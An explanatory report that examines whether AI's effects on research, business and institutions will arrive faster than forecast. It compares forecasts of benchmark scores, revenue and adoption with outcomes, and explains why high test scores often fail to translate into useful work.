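# Will AI progress move from benchmarks into science, business and institutions faster than expected?

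## What exactly does the forecast claim?

The forecast is that AI's effects on research, companies and public bodies will arrive sooner than people expect, and that this will be due more to better ways of setting tasks and checking results than to better models. An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of text, images and other data rather than from rules somebody wrote out. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might have 500 questions, for example, with a model's average as its score. Models now score near the top of many benchmarks, but their effects in these areas remain uneven.

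### From a test score to an effect

A benchmark score is evidence of a capability, meaning what a system can do under good conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Much has to happen before a capability affects anyone. Suppose a model can use a plumber's report and photographs to work out whether a home insurance policy covers water damage. That alone doesn't get any customer paid faster. A software company first has to build the model into a product that connects to the insurer's records. Adoption happens when the insurer buys the product and its staff start using it, regardless of what the insurer gains.

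The work also has to change. If the claims handlers still read every report in full as well as the AI's summary, the insurer has adopted the system but gained nothing. It might gain something by letting small, clear claims skip the queue. The last step in the chain is a measured effect, such as fewer days to payment or fewer wrong refusals. The best evidence of an effect is a randomised trial, in which the insurer randomly assigns claims to handlers with or without the system so that it can attribute any difference to the AI.

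Transfer covers every step from a capability shown in tests to a measurable effect in practice, and the transfer lag is the time this takes. People easily confuse these steps. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned against mistaking capability for deployment in a June 2026 talk, which the company wrote up as *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*. He added that AI activity can be plentiful without being valuable.

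The insurer's managers probably begin with an aim like "use AI to speed up claims", which is too vague to hand to a model. Framing turns that aim into tasks an AI system can do by choosing the problem, supplying context and tools, dividing the work and stating what counts as success. The managers might pick only burst-pipe claims below £2,000. They would supply the policy, the plumber's report and the photographs, then ask first whether the policy covers the cause and second what the repair should cost. They would count an answer as right if an experienced handler would have made the same decision. Employees can also frame tasks badly. At a conference covered in Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said they give AI tasks that are too small, using a chatbot as a search engine, or far too big, asking it to solve billion-dollar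 problems.

A harness, often called a scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools, controls what information it receives and determines when it stops. The insurer's harness would fetch the right policy, keep other customers' files from the model and stop the model before any money left the account.

In a feedback loop, a verifier checks the results, and somebody uses the findings to change the next attempt, the harness or the model. A verifier is a person, program or experiment that can show whether an output is correct. Suppose a senior claims handler reviews fifty of an insurer's automated decisions every Friday and notices that the system keeps approving claims for slow leaks, which the policy excludes. An engineer adds the exclusion to the instructions, and a week later the handler can see whether the error has gone. With a yearly audit instead, the insurer could make that kind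 of correction only once a year.

The capability overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and the value people get from them. An insurer has a large overhang if its staff use a model only to polish the wording of letters when it can do much more.

### Three claims in one forecast

The forecast combines three claims:

- Effects arrive earlier than forecasters expected.
- The transfer lag shrinks.
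- Framing and feedback loops, more than better models, cause the shrinkage.

Effects can arrive early even if the lag stays the same. The lag can also shrink while effects still arrive late, because the capability itself was late. And the lag can shrink mainly because models got better, with framing and feedback playing a minor part. The claim about causes depends on the claim that the lag shrinks, but not the reverse.

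Each claim needs different evidence. To show that something arrived early, we need a date that somebody wrote down beforehand. To show that the lag is shrinking, we need to measure at least two lags, an older one and a newer one. Adoption figures can't replace those measurements. In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, a speaker from the research group said that the diffusion of AI looks extraordinarily fast so far. But diffusion usually means the spread of use, and use can spread through every office of the insurer without shortening the wait for any payment.

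The claim about causes is the hardest to test, since companies tend to change models and harnesses at about the same time. For example, Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, repeated an earlier judgement that Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, became dramatically more useful because of changes to its harness, and that the release of the model Opus 4.5 in November 2025 did not by itself explain the jump. If he is right, this is the mechanism the forecast relies on. But it is one analyst's reading of a period in which both the model and the harness were new, and Thompson originally concluded that the value lies in fitting the two closely together. He has since wavered on how much it matters that the model's own maker builds the harness, partly because he built one himself and partly because Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told him that Microsoft runs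 models from several companies through one harness of its own.

Some well-placed people accept one part of the forecast and reject another. Scott said that the obstacles to deployment do not go away just because somebody scales up a model, which fits the forecast's claim about causes. But he also told the audience not to expect very fast deployment everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the lag will generally shrink. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes nearly the opposite position in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that talk of slow diffusion is an excuse for models that lack the necessary abilities, and that models that really resembled human workers would spread incredibly quickly. On that view, the lag could collapse, but better models would be the cause.

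### Dates and lags

A simple identity keeps the claims apart:

date of effect = date of capability + transfer lag

Suppose forecasters expect a capability in 2028 and its effect three years later, in 2031. If the capability arrives in 2026 and the lag is still three years, the effect comes in 2029. That is two years ahead of the forecast, even though transfer is no faster than expected. Someone who looked only at the date of the effect might well make the mistake of attributing its early arrival to the new harnesses and feedback loops.

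Subtracting what happened from what forecasters expected gives the same point in a form that works for any case:

years early = (expected capability date − actual capability date) + (expected lag − actual lag)

In the example that is 2 + 0. The table sets it beside other ways in which the same forecast could turn out.

| What happens | Capability | Lag | Effect | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
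| Everything goes as expected | 2028 | 3 years | 2031 | 0 |
| Capability comes early, transfer is no faster | 2026 | 3 years | 2029 | 2 |
| Capability comes on time, transfer is faster | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 | 2 |
| Capability comes late, transfer is faster | 2030 | 1 year | 2031 | 0 |

The last row matters because anyone who watched only the final date would miss a real gain in the speed of transfer. The investor David Cahn expected the two quantities to move in opposite directions. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn (2025) predicted that data centres and artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most mental work) would be delayed in the same year that adoption accelerated. Forecasters may also be better at predicting one quantity than the other. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that the underlying technology is easier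 to predict than when companies will deploy it or when it will produce medical cures.

The identity is true by definition, but it is only as exact as the dates that go into it. The date of effect is reasonably clear once somebody has chosen a measure. The date of capability is harder to fix, because a capability is what a system can do under good conditions, and people keep discovering better conditions. Suppose somebody uses a new harness in 2026 to show that a model from 2025 could already judge burst-pipe claims. An analyst who dates the capability to 2025 will find a longer lag than one who dates it to the 2026 demonstration. The sensible rule is to count from the first demonstration, whatever harness it used, and to apply that rule to old and new cases alike. Even so, some of the benefit of better framing will show up as an earlier capability rather than a shorter lag.

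The size of the capability overhang is a poor guide to the lag as well, because it also depends on how fast models improve. The evaluation group METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in human working time. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) cites METR's finding that this length has doubled about every seven months. If practice is three years behind the best models, it is about five doublings behind, and those models can handle tasks some 35 times as long as the ones already absorbed into practice. *18 Predictions for 2026* (2026), by the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, put the newer doubling time at four months. At that pace, a lag of only two years means six doublings, or a factor of 64, so the overhang is nearly twice as large even though the lag is a third shorter. OpenAI warns in the same report that the overhang is growing,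 but this does not show whether transfer is slowing down or speeding up.

### Where the idea comes from

No single author has made all three claims. The forecast combines ideas from people who mostly made narrower claims.

In his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that AI researchers had found a general recipe for solving tasks: train on huge amounts of language, add scale, and let the model reason before it acts. He expected the field to shift from solving problems to defining them, and evaluation to matter more than training. Yao pointed out that AI had beaten champions at chess and Go and most people on bar exams, yet the economy had hardly changed. He called this the utility problem and blamed it on tests that differ from real work in basic ways. The essay is the closest thing to an intellectual source for the emphasis on framing. But Yao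 was writing mainly about which tests researchers should build, not how an insurer should divide up its claims, and he hoped that new tests would force researchers to invent new methods. He said the utility problem might go away pretty soon, or might not.

Nadella emphasizes the harness. In *Looking Ahead to 2026* he wrote of a "model overhang", with capability outpacing people's ability to use it for real-world impact, and expected the industry to move "from models to systems". He used "systems" to mean software that coordinates several models, gives them memory and safe access to tools, and applies rules about who may see what. He did not estimate how long the move would take, and he called it a messy process of discovery.

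OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025) reported that the main constraints on companies were organisational readiness and implementation, and no longer model performance or tooling. Nadella and OpenAI agree that models are not the bottleneck but differ on what is, since Nadella wants more harness engineering, which is a kind of tooling.

In January 2026 OpenAI named this gap the capability overhang and defined it in two ways. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang*, from the same month, defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI estimates this second gap by comparing typical subscribers with the heaviest ones, which it calls an imperfect proxy. The definition by value is more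 demanding, because the gap in value might remain even if every handler at the insurer became a heavy user. The report acknowledges that greater capability alone does not raise productivity, and that access to AI is of little use without the ability and the incentive to apply it in real work. But it is a call for governments to act, not a prediction that the lag will shrink. OpenAI thought the overhang would not disappear on its own and might widen.

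OpenAI did not play down better models either. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Fidji Simo (2026), who leads its products, wrote that raw intelligence would not be enough and that 2026 was about closing the gap, but also promised models that would keep getting better at coding, producing documents and remembering how an organisation works. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, also made closing the gap the priority, but added that in health, science and business "better intelligence translates directly into better outcomes" (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI finance chief says 2026 will be about “practical adoption”*, 2026). If Friar is right, better models themselves account for much of the improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about causes.

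Nielsen made the boldest claim about feedback, though he hedged it. It concerns scaling laws, which are regular relationships in which AI performance rises as developers add more of some ingredient, such as data or computing power. In January 2026 he said only that a new one might appear that year, and he was thinking of research breakthroughs inside the laboratories. By July, in the review of his forecasts in *2026 AI and UX Predictions* (Nielsen, 2026), he also suggested that the next law may be an "operations law", under which the same model becomes much more capable as people surround it with better tools, better evaluators, better memory and better feedback from real work. Nobody has demonstrated the regular relationship that would make this a law, and Nielsen did not expect a single paper to do so. He also saw a limit on feedback, because a model's output grows with computing power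 while checking it takes the attention of senior staff, who are scarce. Unless checking becomes much easier, he wrote, that shortage will limit adoption by companies long before the abilities of AI systems do.

Most of these people have something to sell. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* acknowledges this: "Our business model lets us earn revenue as that use grows." Microsoft sells the kind of system that Nadella described. If customers see little benefit from a product, it suits the vendor to say that the product is fine and they haven't yet learned to use it. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* treated the statements by Nadella and Simo as a shared industry line, and noted that OpenAI was reportedly considering plans priced at up to $20,000 a month, a price that only much better AI agents could justify. Nielsen's operations law would put his own profession at the centre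 of AI progress.

Similar views also come from people with no model to sell. In One Useful Thing's *The Overhang*, Ethan Mollick judged in September 2026 that existing models were already enough to transform large parts of the economy "when properly guided and harnessed", and that people were barely using what those models could do. Mollick was promoting a book on working with AI at the time, and his evidence was a set of his own projects, including a 1977 text adventure that a model rebuilt as a 3D game. The projects are good evidence of what the models can do, but they had an expert user who chose the tasks, spotted the mistakes and asked for second versions, so they show little about how soon an ordinary claims department would get similar results.

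## What did forecasters expect, and where were they wrong?

Most forecasters badly underestimated how much money AI companies would earn. Their forecasts of test scores were accurate for 2025 but much too low for 2026. They slightly underestimated the use of AI at work and expected far more public concern than there was. Most correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

### A survey for 2025

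Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland asked 421 people what would happen by the end of 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Adam Binksmith directs AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and Dean and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A year after the survey, Epoch AI worked with both groups to compare the answers with the outcomes.

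| Measure | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real faults in Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
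| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. Binksmith and colleagues pointed out that, before 2025 had begun, this score already beat the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. Respondents who answered later knew about o3 and raised the overall forecast, which makes it look better than it was.

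Outdated information also contributed to the error on Cybench. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI concluded from respondents' written explanations that some had also failed to extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

These respondents expected unusually fast AI progress. AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI thought they probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else. So where they underestimated progress, most other people would probably have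 underestimated it by more.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey but still made the same large mistake. When she scored her own answers in Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low on revenue. She noted that this reversed the conventional wisdom that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

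### Test scores after 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts for new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from industry, universities and policy organisations. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Economists and think-tank staff made up more than half of the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025, according to one of the panel's own reports (LEAP, 2025). The panel is therefore a broader group than the AI Digest respondents and less easily excited about AI.

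The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026, he scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He had expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most panellists expected. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%, up from 2% less than two years earlier.

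The panel's forecasts were also much too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd gives an even higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. Both figures are far above the forecast for 2026. However, the benchmark's questions change over time, and a reader commented under the institute's post that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems out of 15. On a set that small, the difference between 33% and 53% is only three problems.

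Even forecasts for less than a year ahead were nearly reached within weeks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

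Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small gain at the bottom can signal a large one soon after. Both mistakes were about how fast models improve, not how fast companies adopt them.

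### A famous problem, 28 years early

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who had published at the main AI conferences and in a leading journal for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, Todd reports. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. In November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*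 (2026).

Forecasters who answered later did only a little better. In August and September 2025 the panel's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd put the chance by December 2027 at 7%. Cotra, writing after 2025 had ended, thought that by the end of 2026 AI would probably still be unable to write from scratch a paper fit for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. One result that was given a 10% chance would not prove the panel wrong, but its forecasts were also far too low on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

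The researchers' date also needs some caution as a baseline. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. Staff of the leading AI companies, who would have known most about unreleased models, were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the organisers used to compile their contact list.

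The wording of a question can also move the answer by decades. The same researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every occupation could be automated. Choosing the later date for comparison would make it easier to claim that AI is ahead of expectations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

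Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 specific milestones. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that in the broadest summary their forecasts looked "just right". But since 2016, researchers have repeatedly moved their long-range dates earlier. Their median date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

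### Revenue

The AI Digest respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in December 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

The organisers caused part of this error with a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow about 3.4 times, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even from the correct starting point, the forecast growth would have given just under $22 billion, more than $8 billion below the actual total.

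Some respondents may have thought the question was about total revenue for the year, which is lower than the annualised figure for December when a company is growing fast. Cotra first blamed this misreading for her forecast of $17 billion, since the total for 2025 came very close to that number. She then realised she had multiplied the organisers' starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading hadn't affected her answer.

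Forecasts for 2026 have also been too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but by July the two companies were at $100 billion, according to Todd. Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion for those two companies and xAI. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, the only one of his forecasts that he thinks might prove too optimistic.

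### Work, jobs and public concern

The panel was closer on use at work. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, the experts were asked to predict the percentage of US work hours that a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar one, would estimate were assisted by generative AI. They forecast 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Todd puts the result for the end of 2025 at 5.7%, although he describes it as a share of tasks rather than hours. If the figures are comparable, use was over 40% higher than forecast, but the gap was less than two hours in every hundred worked.

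Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and he finds none. They were right, but this does not support the claim that effects are arriving early. The panel's longer-term forecasts on jobs cannot be checked yet. In late 2025, for example, the median expert expected people with no more than a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies through to 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panellists expected AI to keep the share low, while others pointed to the wider economy.

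Public concern is the clearest case of forecasters expecting too much. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, about three times the actual share. A few forecast more than 5%, partly because they expected job losses to alarm people. Epoch AI suspected that many respondents had just picked a small round number. The question also misses some concern about AI, since someone can worry about it every day and still name the cost of living as the most important problem.

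### Company leaders and AI 2027

Todd's review found that leaders of AI companies were more accurate than their reputation suggests, and only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been a pretty good forecast. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the recent progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

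Company leaders' record looks worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked only one correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so five results are weak evidence of how often leaders are right. But the one correct prediction was about a test result, while Amodei's and Altman's misses were about what AI would do at work. We would expect this pattern if AI capabilities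 arrive roughly on time but take longer to move into practical use than the leaders think.

A prediction can also be marked wrong because it came true late, which is more likely with a one-year deadline. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that publishes about ten predictions each year, has graded 69 of its own since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. By its own account, it got the timing wrong more often than the direction. In 2023, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It graded that prediction as wrong, but someone did later spend that much.

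AI 2027 is a more detailed test. Lifland, Dean and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published this scenario in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might speed up its own development and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Todd says that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. He links to the AI Futures Project's own update for this figure, so the forecasters have partly assessed their own forecast. Measured against the scenario, AI overall is running slightly late, but the scenario shows the course of events the forecasters thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

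Revenue is the exception, as it exceeded even this scenario's forecast. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

### Does early revenue mean a shorter lag?

The 2025 results offer some support for a shorter lag between AI capabilities and their effects. Test scores were generally close to what the AI Digest respondents expected, but revenue was nearly double their forecast. Epoch AI took the revenue figures as a possible counterexample to Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

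This argument is weakened by the fact that five benchmarks are a rough guide to what customers will pay for. Models did much better than expected on OSWorld and Cybench, and they may have improved just as unexpectedly at other things that the survey didn't cover. If so, revenue came early because capability did. The 2026 figures make this more plausible, since FrontierMath scores and the length of tasks that models could complete were ahead of most forecasts in the same months as revenue.

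Revenue measures spending, not value. If an insurer buys an AI system, gains nothing from it and cancels a year later, its payments still add to the AI company's revenue. Spending can also understate value, because a cheap system may save far more than it costs.

Spending on AI seems to have exceeded forecasts by more than its use at work did. AI companies' revenue in 2025 was 90% above the forecast, while the share of work assisted by AI was a little over 40% above its forecast. The comparison is rough, because different people made the two forecasts, and AI companies also sell to consumers and to customers outside the United States. Still, much of the extra revenue may plausibly have come from existing customers using AI more heavily.

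None of the forecasters estimated a lag, such as how many months after a model passes a test a company would gain from it. They forecast benchmark scores and revenue separately, so their errors show that AI companies' sales grew sooner than expected, but not how much of this came from businesses putting AI progress to use faster.

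## Why can a model score high on a test and still do little useful work?

Most benchmarks leave out much of what makes a job hard. Their designers supply everything the model needs, choose tasks a computer can grade, and score each answer separately. Jobs also require far more consistency than a good average score shows. Models score lower on newer tests based on paid work, although those scores are rising fast.

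### How tests differ from jobs

In a benchmark about insurance claims, a model might receive the policy, the plumber's report and three clear photographs, then choose between "covered" and "not covered". A real claims handler may get one blurred photograph, a report with the wrong address and a customer who can't remember when the leak began. She can ring the plumber, or ask a colleague how the team treated a similar case. If she refuses the claim, she has to write a letter that is clear and holds up on appeal, which no simple program can check.

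Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that reasoning tests usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can finish within several hours. Few tests of this kind still challenge models, but models can still fail when a task differs slightly from this format. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40% on this task, which people seem to finish in well under half an hour.

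Automatic grading can also inflate scores. A benchmark designer has to specify a task precisely enough for a program to check the answer. Developers need the same precision for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. As Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, developers can therefore train models on tasks that closely resemble the test. The score then rises faster than the model's general ability.

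An automated test can also check only what somebody thought to specify. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had the company's Claude model build a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could handle the core of the Linux operating system and passed a large fraction of the standard tests. But Kapoor and colleagues report complaints that it failed to compile "hello world", a beginner's program, without extra work.

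Even a correct answer may save no time. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) argues that benchmarks don't show the checking and rework people do afterwards, or the many ways users phrase requests and interpret answers. If a claims handler could settle a claim in eight minutes but needs ten to check the model's decision, the insurer loses two minutes on that claim even when the model is right.

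Tests can also make models look worse than they are. An agent (a model that uses software tools to act on its own) may fail a task it could otherwise have done because a website requires proof that the user is human. Benchmark designers also limit the time and money a model can spend on each task, because long attempts are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times.

### Yao's utility problem

In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao uses the term "utility problem" for AI's small effect on the economy despite its exam results. He attributes the problem to assumptions that researchers rarely question when they design tests.

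One reason is that tests are designed to run without people. The agent receives a task, works alone and gets a score. Customer service, by contrast, usually takes more than one message and one reply. The customer and the company ask each other questions, and the customer may change their mind halfway through.

Researchers also assume that tasks should be independent, so they run each one separately. At work, people do tasks in sequence and learn as they go. Yao gives the example of a Google engineer who gets better at fixing faults as she gets to know the company's code, while an agent fixes many faults in the same code without getting to know it. Researchers have methods for giving models long-term memory, but he thought they lacked benchmarks that would show why it matters.

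Yao argued that these assumptions did little harm while models were weak, because almost any gain in intelligence made a model more useful. Now that a general recipe can train models to beat nearly any test built on these assumptions, models will soon beat harder versions too.

This explains well why scores mislead, but Yao went further and called test design the root cause of the utility problem, without estimating how much of the problem it explains. A perfect test of claims handling would show an insurer which model to buy and give developers a better target, but the insurer would still have to put the model to use.

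### Why small error rates matter

A job often consists of many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never repaired, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

chance of success = *p*ⁿ

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task only about 36% of the time. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes it about 78% of the time. The two models would score 1.5 points apart on a benchmark of single steps.

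Recovery changes the result a great deal. Suppose the model, or a person checking its work, notices and repairs a share *r* of the errors before they do damage. The chance of success becomes:

chance of success = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

| Success per step | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 78% | 88% | 98% |

A model that makes more errors but repairs nine in ten of them can leave fewer uncorrected than a more accurate model that repairs only half. Some errors are much easier to repair than others. A program that crashes usually produces an error message, so an agent can try again, but a wrong payment by an insurer may go unnoticed until the money has left its account.

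Errors are rarely independent, so a model's average score per step doesn't determine how many tasks it completes. A model that gets 98% of steps right across 100 tasks of 50 steps each makes 100 errors. Every task fails if each contains one error, but 98 tasks succeed if all the errors fall in the other two.

Yao had helped create an earlier test of consistency, tau-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. According to the newsletter of the AI company TinyFish, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one try in 2024, but fewer than 25% when it had to succeed on all eight tries. If every try had an independent 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only about 2% of the time. So if the true figure was anywhere near 25%, GPT-4o could do some tasks dependably and failed repeatedly on others.

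Current models are much better, but they are still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they had the necessary ability but didn't always use it.

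Simple probability can explain a fall of this kind, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one model in a trial group had answered wrongly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on these problems than on text. The models also worked without tools that might have caught some mistakes.

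Models are less consistent on office work. One benchmark requires them to find and calculate figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as California's spending on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newest model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

A model that is right 97% of the time may save an insurer little work if nobody knows which 3% of its decisions to check. If it decides 1,000 claims a day, about 30 decisions will be wrong, and staff may have to read all 1,000 to find them. A less accurate model that reliably flags its doubtful cases could save more work.

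### Tests built from paid work

Some researchers have replaced exam questions with work that people do for a living. OpenAI released one such test, GDPval, in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. In one task, the model must write a formal report for a police chief about buying new rifles. Experts compared the model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which, and rated it better, worse or as good. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching people in nearly all sectors.

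OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, which uses longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest among the models the company tested, 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra. That gain can't be added to the 2025 results, because the tasks have changed.

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including architectural drawings, animations, product designs and web apps. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In the first results,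 published in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to company figures in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

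| Test | Tasks | Grader | First result | Newest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
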